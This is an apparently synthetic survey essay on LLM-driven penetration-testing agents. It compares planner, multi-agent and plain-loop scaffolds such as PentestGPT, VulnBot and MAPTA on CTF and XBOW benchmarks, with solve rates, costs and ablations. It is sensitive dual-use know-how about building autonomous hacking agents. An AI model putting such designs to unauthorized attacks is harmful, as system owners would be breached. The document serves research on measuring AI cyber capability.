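# Do reasoning models make specialized hacking-agent scaffolds obsolete?

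## What hacking scaffolds are and why reasoning models put them in question

Penetration testing is attacking a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find its weak points before a criminal does. *PENTESTGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides a test into five phases: reconnaissance (gathering information about the target), scanning (finding which machines and services respond), vulnerability assessment, exploitation (using a weakness to get in) and post-exploitation (extending that access, for instance to a second machine, and writing the report). In practice the phases overlap. Testers survey the whole target, follow one promising lead in depth, give up on it, and return to the survey with what they have learned. Much of their skill is in choosing a lead and knowing when to drop it.

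Since 2023, researchers have tried to automate hacking with large language models. A language model produces only text, so it needs software, called a scaffold (sometimes "harness" or "architecture"), to run commands and return the results. The scaffold determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and in what order it works. Early scaffolds were elaborate, with planners, task trees and teams of role-playing agents. Developers have since trained reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before they answer or act. These models now solve many of the same tasks with little more than a command line and a loop, so it is no longer obvious what the elaborate scaffolds add.

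*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong et al., 2026) reviews 81 papers and traces how each generation of systems ran into a different bottleneck. In 2023, a person had to type in every command the model suggested. Agents from 2023 and 2024 ran their own commands, but in long tests the accumulated output degraded their reasoning. From 2024 to 2025, developers split the work among several cooperating agents. Since 2025, some groups have trained the model itself, rewarding it when an attack verifiably succeeds, so the model may now do part of what a scaffold used to do.

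Much of the evidence comes from capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. The organizer hides a text string, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable program or website. Submitting the flag proves that the attack worked, so a computer can grade any number of attempts. A single guess seldom solves a task. *InterCode* (2023), which turned a set of these tasks into an early test for language models, describes how both people and agents explore, fail and debug.

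### One turn of a plain agent

Suppose an agent has to find a flag somewhere in a folder. The software sends the model a text containing the task, a description of the available tools and the session record, which is still empty. The model replies with a request to list the files, but it cannot run the command itself. *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, explains that the programmer's code runs the tool and returns the result in a new message. The software therefore lists the files, adds the request and the output to the record, and sends the longer text back. If the list includes an image and a compressed archive, for example, the model can then ask to open the archive. The loop repeats until the model submits a flag, gives up, or reaches its limit on turns or tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write).

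Many agents also have the model write a short thought before each command, a pattern called ReAct, for reasoning and acting. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), another survey, calls it a natural fit for interactive security tasks because each command changes what the agent knows.

A plain agent is a model in such a loop with no security-specific parts. Default coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are also plain agents, although they have features beyond the basic loop. Claude Code, for example, can start sub-agents on its own, but it rarely did so on the hacking tasks in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). It worked almost entirely by reading files and running shell commands.

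A specialized scaffold changes the loop at one or more points:

- Before the first command, one model call writes a plan and another carries it out. This is a planner-executor framework.
- Several model instances, each with its own instructions and its own record, share the work, often with one of them directing the others. This is a multi-agent framework.
- Code saves discoveries in a file or database outside the model's view and puts the relevant ones back when they matter.
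- Developers add security tools with fixed input and output formats, or a library of documentation that the model can search.
- A search procedure keeps several lines of attack open and picks the one to extend next.
- A checker reviews a command before it runs, or tests a claimed success afterwards.

### What the models of 2023 could not do

Developers had good reasons for this machinery. In their 2023 study, Deng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on 13 practice machines, divided into 182 sub-tasks. A human expert typed in whatever the model proposed, even when it was plainly wrong, and reported the result without comment. GPT-4, the best of the three, completed 95 of the sub-tasks but only 5 of the machines. It could do many individual steps but often failed to connect them.

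The researchers then sorted the causes of failure in 195 trials. Lost context came first, with 74 cases: the model no longer had an earlier result that it needed. False commands followed with 55, and deadlocks, where the session went round in circles, with 45. The models misread scan output 40 times and source code 37 times, and 34 times could not produce a working exploit. (The counts add up to more than 195, so some trials must have failed for several reasons.)

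Several limits explain those figures. The models had short context windows, meaning they could take in only a small amount of text at once. The study gives GPT-4's window as 32,000 tokens in one passage and 8,000 in another, both far below the million tokens that newer models accept. When a session outgrew the window, the oldest findings dropped out. The models also gave less weight to older findings that still fit, pursuing the most recent one to exhaustion and leaving other openings unexplored. They tended to suggest guessing passwords by brute force wherever they met a login, which was the most common unnecessary step in the study. They also got commands wrong, usually by misconfiguring a suitable tool and occasionally by inventing one that did not exist.

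*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two more weaknesses to these. Models were weak at following instructions, so it was safer to give each agent one narrow role than to give one agent many duties. They also knew little about security tools, which made it worthwhile to fetch documentation during the test. PentestGPT, the system from the 2023 study, addressed the earlier problems with separate modules for planning, writing commands and condensing output. By 2026 its lead author was arguing that many such parts had been workarounds for temporary weaknesses.

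### What reasoning training changes

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that reinforcement learning taught o1 to recognize and correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one fails. The last habit is the most relevant to the failures of 2023, because task trees were supposed to keep models from getting stuck on a single approach. On a difficult school mathematics contest, o1 solved 74% of the problems in one attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training. But a mathematics problem doesn't test how a model responds to new information partway through, such as a scan that turns up an unexpected service.

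Reasoning then became part of the tool loop. OpenAI (2025) used reinforcement learning to train its o3 and o4-mini models to use tools and to reason about when to use them, so that they could change course based on what a tool returned. According to Anthropic's guide, a model in the older arrangement reasons once at the start and then issues one tool call after another, while a model with "interleaved thinking" can reason again after every result. In a penetration test, the model can therefore draw up a plan, check it against the latest output and revise it before the next command, all inside the plain loop. In many models, developers can turn extended reasoning on or off, a setting called thinking mode, which lets researchers compare the same model with and without it.

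Built-in reasoning has already made at least one small scaffold part largely unnecessary. Anthropic once recommended a "think" tool, which gave Claude a dedicated place to write out its reasoning during a complex task. The company now advises developers to use Claude's built-in extended thinking instead in most cases.

Reasoning uses tokens, so inference-time compute, the amount of computing an evaluator allows while the model works, matters more than it did. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied its effect at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They used a simple ReAct-style loop with three general additions: much larger token budgets, automatic summaries of earlier turns when the record grew too long, and permission to submit again after a wrong answer. Their cybersecurity results came from earlier AISI runs under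 a nearly identical protocol, with up to 50 million tokens for a CTF task and 100 million for an attack on a simulated network. Larger budgets raised scores substantially, and newer models reached higher scores when the budget was large, so a plain agent that fails under a tight limit may simply have run out of tokens.

Early baselines were very restrictive. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, started from a loop that allowed ten commands per task, showed the model only its last five exchanges and cut each output to 500 characters. Under those conditions o1-preview solved 49 of 85 tasks in one attempt, GPT-4 solved 40 and GPT-4o 26. The only reasoning model, o1-preview, did best, but its lead over GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4's lead over GPT-4o, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning training.

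Trends over time are more suggestive. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the best models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models emerged in late 2024. It measured length by how long a human expert would need. Two later models beat that trend. AISI used a simple scaffold throughout, but says in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that stronger scaffolds and more tokens would raise the success rates further.

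This could threaten planners in particular because a planner produces written instructions for the model's next step. If the model can write equally good instructions itself and update them after each command, the separate call adds expense and a chance of misunderstanding. Such a planner is a compensating part, meaning that it stands in for something the model does badly, and it should lose value as models improve.

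Other parts of a scaffold are complementary, meaning that they supply what the model lacks however well it reasons. Reasoning can't put a missing program on the machine, for example. A capable model with a shell and internet access may install the program or write a substitute, so whether a tool is complementary depends largely on what the loop permits. Reasoning also doesn't preserve its own results, because it takes up space in the same context window as everything else. If the surrounding code fails to pass Claude's earlier reasoning back with a tool result, that reasoning is lost, even when no error appears. Automatic summaries can lose information too. In McFadyen and colleagues' main setup, a summary written by the model replaced the earlier turns once the record passed 130,000 tokens. If such a summary omits a password found in the first hour, the model can recover it only by finding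 it again or by reading it from a file where the scaffold or the model had saved it.

### Benchmarks and measures

InterCode-CTF is the oldest of the common benchmarks. It has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a high-school-level practice site, each in its own software container. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in 2023. By December 2024, Turtayev and colleagues had solved 81 of the 85 tasks they could use, so the benchmark can no longer show much difference between good agents. Some of the answers may also have been in the training data. When an agent was told to submit flags without doing the tasks, it got nine right, though it found seven of them so quickly that the researchers thought those tasks were just easy. The benchmark is now useful mainly for comparing older models.

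The XBOW benchmark consists of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications. In the usual setup, the agent receives only a web address. The benchmark's makers published no official solutions, to keep them out of training data. Most of the tasks take one to three steps, according to Deng and colleagues (2026), so XBOW is a good test of whether an agent can find and exploit a web flaw but a weak test of long-range planning.

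GOAD, short for Game of Active Directory, is a practice Windows network of five hosts. Active Directory is the Microsoft system companies use to manage accounts and permissions. An attacker has to chain five to ten steps, using what they learn from one host on the next, so planning and memory matter. But with only five hosts, one more success raises the score by 20 percentage points.

A cyber range is a simulated network on which an agent attempts a whole multi-step attack. AISI built one called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, because even expert CTF tasks test skills in isolation. The score is the number of steps completed, so an agent gets credit for partial progress. AISI's ranges are small and undefended, and the agent starts with access, so success on them does not show that a model could break into a company that monitors its network.

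The first three benchmarks share some weaknesses. Their designers made every target breakable, whereas a real system may have no usable flaw. Most CTF benchmarks use all-or-nothing scoring, so an agent that completes every step except the last gets the same zero as one that never started. Memorized answers also distort results. He et al. describe a comparison of the same agent on a fixed benchmark and in live competitions, which revealed 71 cases of flags recalled from training data. Excluding those cases lowered the mean success rate by 29%.

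The number of attempts matters as much as the choice of benchmark. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved in one attempt, and pass@k is the share solved at least once in k attempts. If every task had the same chance p of success, k independent attempts would solve a share of 1 − (1 − p)^k. GPT-4o in the ten-command loop scored about 30% on one attempt, so by this formula it should have reached 97% in ten, but it reached only 50%. This is because tasks differ in difficulty, and the agent keeps failing some of them however often it tries. Relying on pass@k also means assuming that someone can recognize the successful attempt, which is easy when the task has a flag but often isn't in a real test.

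To isolate what a scaffold contributes, researchers must run the specialized system and a plain agent on the same model. The architecture residual in such a model-matched comparison is the specialized system's solve rate minus the plain agent's. A residual of zero means that both solved the same share of the tasks.

### Three claims in one word

Calling scaffolds obsolete could mean that they no longer raise the solve rate, or that they no longer reduce cost or improve reliability enough to be worth using. It could also mean only that the parts that compensate for a model's weaknesses have lost their value, while the parts that complement its abilities have kept theirs. The evidence can support one of these claims and contradict another, sometimes within a single experiment.

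Bouchari and colleagues ran three agents on 30 XBOW tasks, three times per task, all with the reasoning model GPT-5. The simplest was a single agent with a shell and a Python tool, close to a plain agent apart from its CTF instructions. The most elaborate added a planner and an evaluator that could send a proposed command back for revision. Both solved 19 of the 30 tasks at least once, so the residual on pass@3 is zero. But the single agent succeeded in 45 of 90 runs and the elaborate one in 53, a residual of about nine points on pass@1. In these results, whether scaffolds still appear to raise the solve rate depends on which metric is used.

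| GPT-5 on 30 XBOW tasks | Single agent | With planner and evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once in three runs | 19 | 19 |
| Solved in all three runs | 12 | 16 |
| Average cost per task | $0.90 | $0.59 |
| Average time per run | 337 seconds | 926 seconds |

The elaborate scaffold did better on cost and consistency, but it took almost three times as long. The study had only 30 tasks, and four of them account for the whole difference in consistency. It also ran Claude Code, which solved 19 tasks in a single pass at $1.26 each. This result isn't directly comparable with the specialized system's, although the two appear tied, because Claude Code ran a different model, Opus 4.5, and had one attempt per task while the others had three.

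Testing the claim about compensating parts requires a different kind of experiment, in which developers remove one part at a time as the model improves. Anthropic has described doing this with a scaffold for building software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as its context window filled, so the engineer had periodically cleared the context and started a new agent with a handover note. Opus 4.5 mostly lost that habit, so the engineer removed the resets. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into short sprints. The engineer kept the planner, because without it the model started building immediately and produced less ambitious programs. The evaluator also stayed, but ran only once, at the end.

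This work involved building applications rather than hacking, and the findings rest largely on one person's judgment of the results. The evaluator was unnecessary on tasks the new model handled reliably by itself, but it still caught real faults on tasks at the edge of the model's ability. That pattern should apply to hacking too, so whether part of a scaffold is obsolete depends on the task's difficulty as well as the model. A benchmark full of short, easy targets will make almost any scaffold look unnecessary.

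## Planners and task trees

PentestGPT was one of the first scaffolds for penetration testing. Deng and colleagues built it around a tree of tasks because they had seen GPT-4 lose track of earlier findings and pursue the latest one exhaustively. They modeled this design on human teams, in which a lead tester keeps track of the whole job and gives each junior tester a single task that can be done without knowing the rest.

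### One round of PentestGPT

PentestGPT has three modules, each with its own conversation with the language model. The reasoning module keeps the plan and picks the next task, as a lead tester would. The generation module turns that task into commands. The parsing module shortens tool output, web pages, source code and the user's instructions before passing them to the other modules.

The plan is a "pentesting task tree", in which each node has a set of named attributes, such as a task's status. The model reads and writes the tree as an indented list. The entry for port scanning might be labeled "completed" and list the open ports, while the entry for the web server is labeled "ongoing" and has two untried tasks beneath it. The list is far shorter than the session it summarizes, so it still fits in the context window when the full record no longer would.

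A round goes like this:

1. The user describes the target and the reasoning module writes a first tree. In later rounds it revises the tree after each result.
2. The system checks that only leaves (entries with nothing beneath them) have changed. One result should affect the task just attempted and leave the higher levels alone, so a change elsewhere suggests that the model has made something up. In that case the tree goes back to the model for correction.
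3. The reasoning module lists the tasks that are ready to try.
4. It judges which of them is most likely to lead to a successful attack and passes that one on.
5. The generation module opens a new conversation, so that earlier commands can't distract the model. It expands the task into detailed steps, then turns each step into a command or a description of what to click.
6. A person carries out the instructions and returns the result.

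On a practice machine called Carrier, for example, the tree's only untried task at first was to identify the services behind three open ports. The result added two candidates to the tree, the web server and the remote-login service. The model chose the web server as the more likely weak point, and the generation module proposed a standard scanner for it.

Nakano, Fayyazi and colleagues (2025) report in *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* that PentestGPT has no function that performs the check in step 2. If they are right, the released program relied on the model to keep its own tree in order, and the check may have been weaker in practice than described.

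Deng and colleagues decided against giving the model a longer context window, partly because a single scan of a website's directories can produce thousands of tokens, so even a 32,000-token window might not hold a whole test. The models also favored recent material even when everything fitted. A searchable database of past output didn't solve the problem either, because many results were nearly identical and searches mixed them up. Today's much larger windows solve the size problem, but a larger window doesn't by itself correct the bias toward recent material.

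Besides typing, the person in step 6 described images in words and could question the reasoning module or correct the tree. Testers were supposed to add no advice of their own in the experiments, but they did adjust commands written for an older version of a tool when testing the bare models. PentestGPT's 2023 scores therefore reflect a person following a model's advice and aren't comparable with the scores of agents that run their own commands. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) later tested the system both ways on 12 vulnerable web scenarios. PentestGPT succeeded 39% of the time when a person carried out its instructions and 31% when the process was automated.

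### What the tree added

The best-known result from the 2023 study is that PentestGPT completed 228.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-3.5 used directly. GPT-3.5 alone completed 42 of the 182 sub-tasks, so PentestGPT completed 138. Deng and colleagues also report a 58.6% increase over GPT-4 alone. One version of their paper lists 87 completed sub-tasks for GPT-4 (another has 95), and 58.6% more than 87 is also 138. The matching totals imply that PentestGPT was running GPT-4 in both comparisons, which makes 58.6% the gain over the same model used directly. Nearly half of the 96 extra sub-tasks in the GPT-3.5 comparison therefore came from switching to a better model.

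That is still a large gain, and GPT-4 also completed more whole machines, eight of the 13 with PentestGPT compared with five alone. On the four machines of medium difficulty, its completed sub-tasks rose from 27 to 57. GPT-3.5 went only from one machine to two, and neither model completed either of the two hard machines. Deng and colleagues explain GPT-3.5's small gain and the failures on the hard machines by saying that the scaffold organizes what the model knows about security but doesn't add to it.

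For example, the tree helped GPT-4 attack a machine that required combining a weakness in a file-transfer service with a feature of the web server. GPT-4 alone found the weakness but never connected it with the web server. With the tree, it switched between the two services, noticed that they shared the same files, and completed the attack. PentestGPT still had some bad habits, such as trying to guess passwords for the remote-login service on every machine that had one.

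The researchers also removed one module at a time, and the results make it harder to credit the tree alone. Without the reasoning module and its tree, the system completed only 53.6% as many sub-tasks as the full version, fewer than GPT-4 completed with no scaffold. The generation module was still filling the conversation with detailed steps, which Deng and colleagues think buried the information the model needed. When they kept the tree and removed the generation module, the system did only slightly better than GPT-4 alone. The tree seems to have been useful mainly when a separate conversation wrote the commands. Removing the parsing module made little difference because GPT-4's context window was usually big enough for the raw output.

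(Deng and colleagues also ran PentestGPT on ten machines then open to competitors on the practice platform HackTheBox, for $131.50 in total. The paper gives several different counts of its successes there, between four and eight, so the result is hard to use.)

Later systems removed the person. *HackSynth* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2024) puts two model calls in a loop. A planner writes one command, software runs it inside an isolated Linux container, and a summarizer adds the output to a running history, which is the planner's only record of earlier steps. This planner does little more than choose the next command, as the model in a plain agent does. Components called planners differ widely in how much planning they do, so results for one may not carry over to another.

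### Fixing the tree in advance

PentestGPT's model has to write its own tree and keep it accurate. Nakano and colleagues moved that work into ordinary code. They built a fixed tree of 30 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of the tactics and techniques that attackers use. Each entry has a description, a status, a space for findings and a list of the techniques that may follow it. The model proposes commands, summarizes the output and recommends whether to mark the technique as complete. It then picks the next technique from the permitted list. If a technique fails, the model returns to the previous choice and selects another. Five invalid commands in a row count as a failure. As in the 2023 study, a tester ran the commands.

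The researchers compared this fixed tree with PentestGPT on ten HackTheBox machines, divided into 103 sub-tasks.

| Share of sub-tasks completed | PentestGPT's own tree | Fixed tree |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13.5% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 16.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 | 75.7% | 78.6% |

Llama-3-8B, a small model that can run on a local computer, came close to GPT-4 once it had the fixed tree. GPT-4 completed three more sub-tasks with the fixed tree, a difference small enough to be chance, and completed five machines with either tree.

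The weaker models did badly with PentestGPT because they couldn't maintain the task tree. When a tester gave Gemini the results of a scan, it rewrote the tree from scratch and recommended the same scan again. The researchers stopped an attempt after three repetitive or unhelpful replies, and several attempts with the weaker models ended after only six queries.

This also helps explain why, in the 2023 results, the tree helped GPT-4 more than GPT-3.5. Keeping a plan up to date takes skill, so a scaffold that asks the model to do it can fail the models that most need a plan. A self-written tree may therefore be most useful to models of middling ability, which can maintain one but still need it. The fixed tree's results are closer to what we would expect from a scaffold that compensates for a model's weaknesses, with a gain of 58 percentage points for Llama and three for GPT-4.

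Both sides of the comparison used a tree, though, and none of the models was a reasoning model. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could keep its own tree about as well as code could, but it didn't test whether GPT-4 needed one.

Even GPT-4 needed far fewer queries with the fixed tree. The counts for the ten machines add up to 1,334 queries with PentestGPT and 530 with the fixed tree, and the average prompt was about the same length in both. Much of the difference came from no longer asking the model to rewrite the tree. But a plain agent has no tree to rewrite, so the fixed tree was partly just removing work that PentestGPT had added.

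A fixed tree also limits an agent to the techniques the tree's designers included. Nakano and colleagues expect agents with more freedom to overtake it as models get better at planning, because those agents can try techniques outside the catalog. They expect the fixed tree to remain useful with small models and in audits where the client wants to limit what the attacker may do, a need that better reasoning doesn't remove.

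### GPT-5 with an evaluator and a planner

Bouchari and colleagues, at two universities in Turin and at Huawei, tested planning with a reasoning model. The previous section compared only their simplest and most elaborate agents. Judging how much of the improvement came from the planner also requires the version in between.

The researchers first solved all 30 of their XBOW tasks by hand so that they could tell where each agent went wrong. The tasks cover 14 types of vulnerability. The simplest version is a single agent, the executor, which explores the site, chooses an attack and carries it out. The next version adds an evaluator. Before each command, the executor states its reason, and the evaluator scores that reason. The evaluator can block a command up to three times, giving written advice each time. It judges each command separately, so it can't tell whether the whole attack makes sense.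 The full version starts with reconnaissance. A planner then identifies the likely vulnerability and writes a plan of attack for both the executor and the evaluator. Every run had a limit of 50 steps.

| GPT-5, 30 tasks, three runs each | Executor | Executor and evaluator | Planner, executor and evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Solved in all three runs | 12 | 14 | 16 |
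| Successful runs, out of 90 | 45 | 50 | 53 |
| Average steps | 31.6 | 28.8 | 24.1 |
| Average cost | $0.90 | $0.64 | $0.59 |
| Average time | 337 s | 799 s | 926 s |

The evaluator accounts for five of the full version's eight extra successful runs, 26 of the 31 cents saved and most of the added time. In Bouchari and colleagues' own figures, the planner brought the largest improvement of any component only in the number of steps, although they conclude that it did so overall. They never ran the planner without the evaluator, or the reconnaissance step without the planner. Some of the improvement may come from looking around the site before starting, which a plain agent could also do if a line in its instructions told it to.

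The full version is more reliable. On the tasks each version could solve at all, a single run succeeded 79% of the time with the executor alone, 88% with the evaluator added and 93% with the planner as well. This matters most to someone who can try only once. With repeated attempts, three executor runs together solve 19 tasks in about 1,010 seconds, while one run of the full version takes slightly less time and solves between 17 and 18 on average. But the three executor runs would cost $2.70 per task, compared with $0.59 for the full version, so the planner and evaluator gave GPT-5 roughly the same coverage on these tasks for less money.

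Replacing GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, with GPT-5 raised the number of tasks solved from 9 to 19 out of 30. Adding the extra scaffold parts to GPT-5 raised it no further. The two models differ in more than reasoning training, and the study tested GPT-4.1 only with the executor, so it can't show whether planners helped older models and stopped helping once models could reason. A planner might have raised GPT-4.1 to, say, 15 tasks by compensating for weak reasoning that GPT-5 no longer has. It might also have left GPT-4.1 at nine, which would mean that the planner never affected coverage.

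The Claude Code result has a similar gap, because Bouchari and colleagues didn't run Opus 4.5 inside their own scaffold and so can't say whether a planner would have made it cheaper to run or more reliable. In its single pass with Opus 4.5, Claude Code did slightly better than an average run of the full GPT-5 version. It took only 285 seconds per task but averaged 46 steps, nearly twice as many as the GPT-5 version. The result does show that an agent with no security-specific planner could match their best coverage.

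### What a planner still does for a reasoning model

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent design, argues that reasoning models now do part of the search for a plan internally. In its account, external planning code remains but takes on other jobs, such as enforcing safety limits, controlling access to tools and saving the agent's progress. The Turin experiment suggests that this code could also keep a run on course and end it when the plan has failed.

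Bouchari and colleagues looked for signs of this in the evaluator's rejections. Without a planner, the evaluator rejected 5% of the executor's steps on easy tasks, 15% on medium ones and 18% on hard ones. With a planner, it rejected 11%, 15% and 13%. The researchers infer that the planner absorbs some of the difficulty that would otherwise lead to rejected commands. That is plausible for hard tasks, but there were only four. On easy tasks the rate roughly doubled, perhaps because the evaluator now had a plan to compare each command with.

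They also argue that without a plan, failing agents get caught in a loop of rejection and revision, but the numbers give this little support. Failed runs did contain more rejections, but they were also much longer. On easy tasks, the evaluator rejected about three commands in 50 steps in failed runs and one in nine steps in successful runs, so the rejection rate was lower in the failures. The planner also didn't consistently close the gap in rejection rates between solved and unsolved tasks. On hard tasks, the rates for solved and unsolved tasks were 16% and 19% without the planner, and 9% and 14% with it.

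The point at which agents gave up is better evidence. Successful runs took about 11 steps in all three versions, so the planner didn't shorten the winning attacks. In failed runs, the executor alone often continued to the 50-step limit, while the version with a planner stopped after about 40 steps on average. All three versions could declare a task unsolvable, but the plan seems to have given the agent a reason to stop, because there was less left to try once the planned attack had failed.

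If the executor's failed runs used nearly all of their 50 steps, about half of the saving in steps came from fewer failures and half from abandoning failing runs sooner. Late steps probably also cost the most, since the model has to process a longer record each time. That would explain why the average cost fell by 34% when the number of steps fell by only 24%.

Stopping early did no visible harm here, because the agents that persisted didn't solve any more tasks. It might hurt under the much larger budgets McFadyen and colleagues used, where scores kept rising as the model continued.

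Bouchari and colleagues call the pattern in the executor's wasted steps "scholar-like enumeration". In one run, the agent confirmed a usable flaw at step 9, then made six unrelated checks before returning to the flaw and finding the flag at step 22. In another, it found a way past a website's filter by step 31, but dropped it and spent most of its remaining steps searching image files. GPT-5's mistake in these two runs was the opposite of GPT-4's in 2023, which was to stay with one lead for too long.

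The second run would have failed even with a planner, though. The task involved cross-site scripting, an attack that runs code in another user's browser, and none of the agents had a browser to test it with. The full version's planner identified the right vulnerability in 23 of the 30 tasks, and the agent solved 19 of those. The four it failed included all three cross-site scripting tasks.

In the other seven tasks, neither the planner nor Claude Code recognized the vulnerability. Both agents consistently missed flaws in business logic, where an application works as its programmers intended but its rules can be abused. Bouchari and colleagues see recognition as the main bottleneck and suggest improving the planner. But their planner is another call to GPT-5, so it has the same knowledge of vulnerabilities as the executor. It can apply that knowledge earlier and more systematically, which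 fits the finding that the planner improved consistency but didn't increase the number of tasks solved.

PentestGPT's developers have since tested a simpler kind of planning, using the same models with and without it. By mid-2026, Deng and colleagues had moved the task tree into a "legacy" mode, still with a person in the loop, and rebuilt the main tool around Claude Code and Codex. A separate research version kept a tree and added a search procedure. The rebuilt tool works in fixed stages. In a CTF task, it does reconnaissance, then exploitation, then a written walkthrough, and each stage receives the findings of the one before. To find out what the stages added, the developers combined the stages' instructions into a single prompt for one plain agent. They ran both versions on ten medium and hard XBOW tasks with four models, according to the project's public repository, *Automated Penetration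 Testing Agentic Framework Powered by Large Language Models*.

| Solved, out of 10 | Three stages | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 5 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 | 4 |
| All four models | 21 of 40 | 22 of 40 |

The single agent was also faster, and with the two OpenAI models it used 13.0 million tokens, compared with 21.8 million for the staged version. This is the opposite of the cost result from Turin, but the staged version is quite different from the Turin scaffold. It has no evaluator to block unpromising commands, and it spends some of its tokens on a walkthrough that doesn't count toward a flag-based score. With ten tasks per model, a difference of two tasks could easily be chance. Only Claude Sonnet did better with stages, which the developers attribute to Sonnet running out of time as a single agent.

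## Teams of agents, validators and repeated attempts

In a multi-agent framework, each agent keeps its own record and sees only what the others pass on. Developers divided the work this way mainly so that output from one part of a test wouldn't bury what the model needed in another, and so that when one kind of attack failed, a fresh agent could try a different kind without seeing a long record of failures. Some teams of agents also include one that only checks whether a claimed attack works.

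### A supervisor with specialists

*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents a three-level team of agents that Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues built and first described in 2024. A planner explores a website and decides which kinds of attack look promising. A manager then sends in specialists from a set of six, most of which handle a single class of web vulnerability and have documents about it. Every agent runs on GPT-4.

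A GPT-4 agent working alone struggled to explore many different vulnerabilities in one session. Once it had gone deep into one kind of attack, it had trouble switching to another. The team was meant to fix this by having another specialist take over with an empty record. PentestGPT addressed the same problem by keeping a written list of untried leads.

The researchers tested the team on 14 real vulnerabilities that they call zero-days, a term that normally means flaws nobody has made public. These flaws had public descriptions, but the researchers kept the agents from looking them up, as *AutoPentest* (2025), a paper on a later team scaffold, points out. The team exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities at least once in five runs, and 18% of single runs succeeded. If every vulnerability had the same 18% chance of being exploited in each run, the team would have exploited about 63% of them in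 five runs, so there were probably some it could not exploit however often it tried.

Zhu and colleagues report an improvement of up to 4.3 times over earlier agent frameworks. Part of that gain may come from the specialists' documents, because each specialist brings knowledge as well as a fresh start. The fresh start seems to compensate for models' tendency to stick with a failing approach, which reasoning training teaches them to change.

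### VulnBot's three phases

VulnBot divides a penetration test by phase instead of by type of attack. Before building it, Kong, Hu and colleagues (*VulnBot*, 2025) studied why freely downloadable models fail by running two Llama models, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, on the 22 basic tasks of the AutoPenBench benchmark. They attributed 42% of the 203 failures to lost context, 20% to tools that failed and 19% to wrong command parameters. Lost context was also the leading cause of failure in the 2023 PentestGPT study, but the Llama models had 128,000-token context windows. Some of their failures may not have been memory problems, because in reconnaissance, where lost context was most common, the models often misunderstood the opening task description.

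VulnBot has one role for reconnaissance, one for scanning and one for exploitation, each with its own tools. Within a phase, it works like this:

1. A planner writes a list of tasks and marks which ones depend on others. Logging in to a machine, for example, has to come before listing its running processes. Kong and colleagues call this list a task graph.
2. A generator turns the next task into a command, and an executor runs it. If the output exceeds 8,000 characters, the model extracts the important parts.
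3. Another model call judges whether the task succeeded. The planner keeps the completed tasks and reworks the failed ones.
4. At the end of the phase, a summarizer writes up the results for the next role, including any access the agents have already gained.

On the full benchmark of 33 tasks, the bare 405-billion-parameter Llama solved three and VulnBot, running the same model, solved ten. Those counts appear to include any task solved at least once in five runs. Over all 165 runs, VulnBot succeeded in 19 and the bare model in seven, so VulnBot's architecture added about 21 percentage points on pass@5 and seven on pass@1. GPT-4o in a simple loop solved seven tasks, according to the benchmark's developers, although it could take 30 to 60 steps while VulnBot had 15. Switching to a better model, without a team of agents, therefore brought more than half of VulnBot's gain over the bare Llama.

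Kong and colleagues then removed one part at a time and repeated the 11 tasks based on real, published vulnerabilities.

| Llama 3.1-405B on 11 real-world tasks | Sub-tasks completed | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 29 | 0 |
| Full VulnBot | 55 | 3 |
| Without separate roles | 32 | 0 |
| Without the task graph | 37 | 0 |
| Without the summarizer | 27 | 0 |

They conclude that every part is vital. Their results also show that dividing the work achieves little by itself. Without the summarizer, the three roles did no better than the bare model, because the agent that had to exploit a weakness never received the scanning agent's findings. A single agent doesn't need a summarizer for that purpose, since everything is already in its record. The summarizer was therefore partly solving a problem that dividing the work had created, much as the fixed attack tree in the previous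 section saved work that PentestGPT had created.

Neither Llama model is a reasoning model. VulnBot is good evidence that a team of agents helped a fairly weak model, but it can't show whether a reasoning model would benefit too.

### MAPTA's coordinator, workers and validator

David and Gervais (2025), in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, used a reasoning model, GPT-5. Their system, MAPTA, has three roles. A coordinator works out how to attack the target, then either runs commands itself or hands a narrower job to a sandbox agent. Each sandbox agent has its own conversation with the model, but they all share a software container, so each can use files or login cookies that another saves. When the coordinator has a candidate attack, a validation agent carries it out and returns a pass or a fail with evidence.

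The separate conversations were meant to keep the coordinator's record short. The validator was meant to filter out vulnerabilities that exist only in theory, which automated security tools often report.

MAPTA solved 80 of the 104 XBOW tasks, or 76.9%, for $21.38 in total. But its coordinator worked alone on these tasks, with a shell and a Python tool, and finding the flag took the place of validation. David and Gervais thought one agent was enough because the applications were fairly simple and came without source code. The best-known result of a "multi-agent" system is therefore the result of a single agent with a specialized prompt. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) also notes that the score was published without a comparison that held the model constant.

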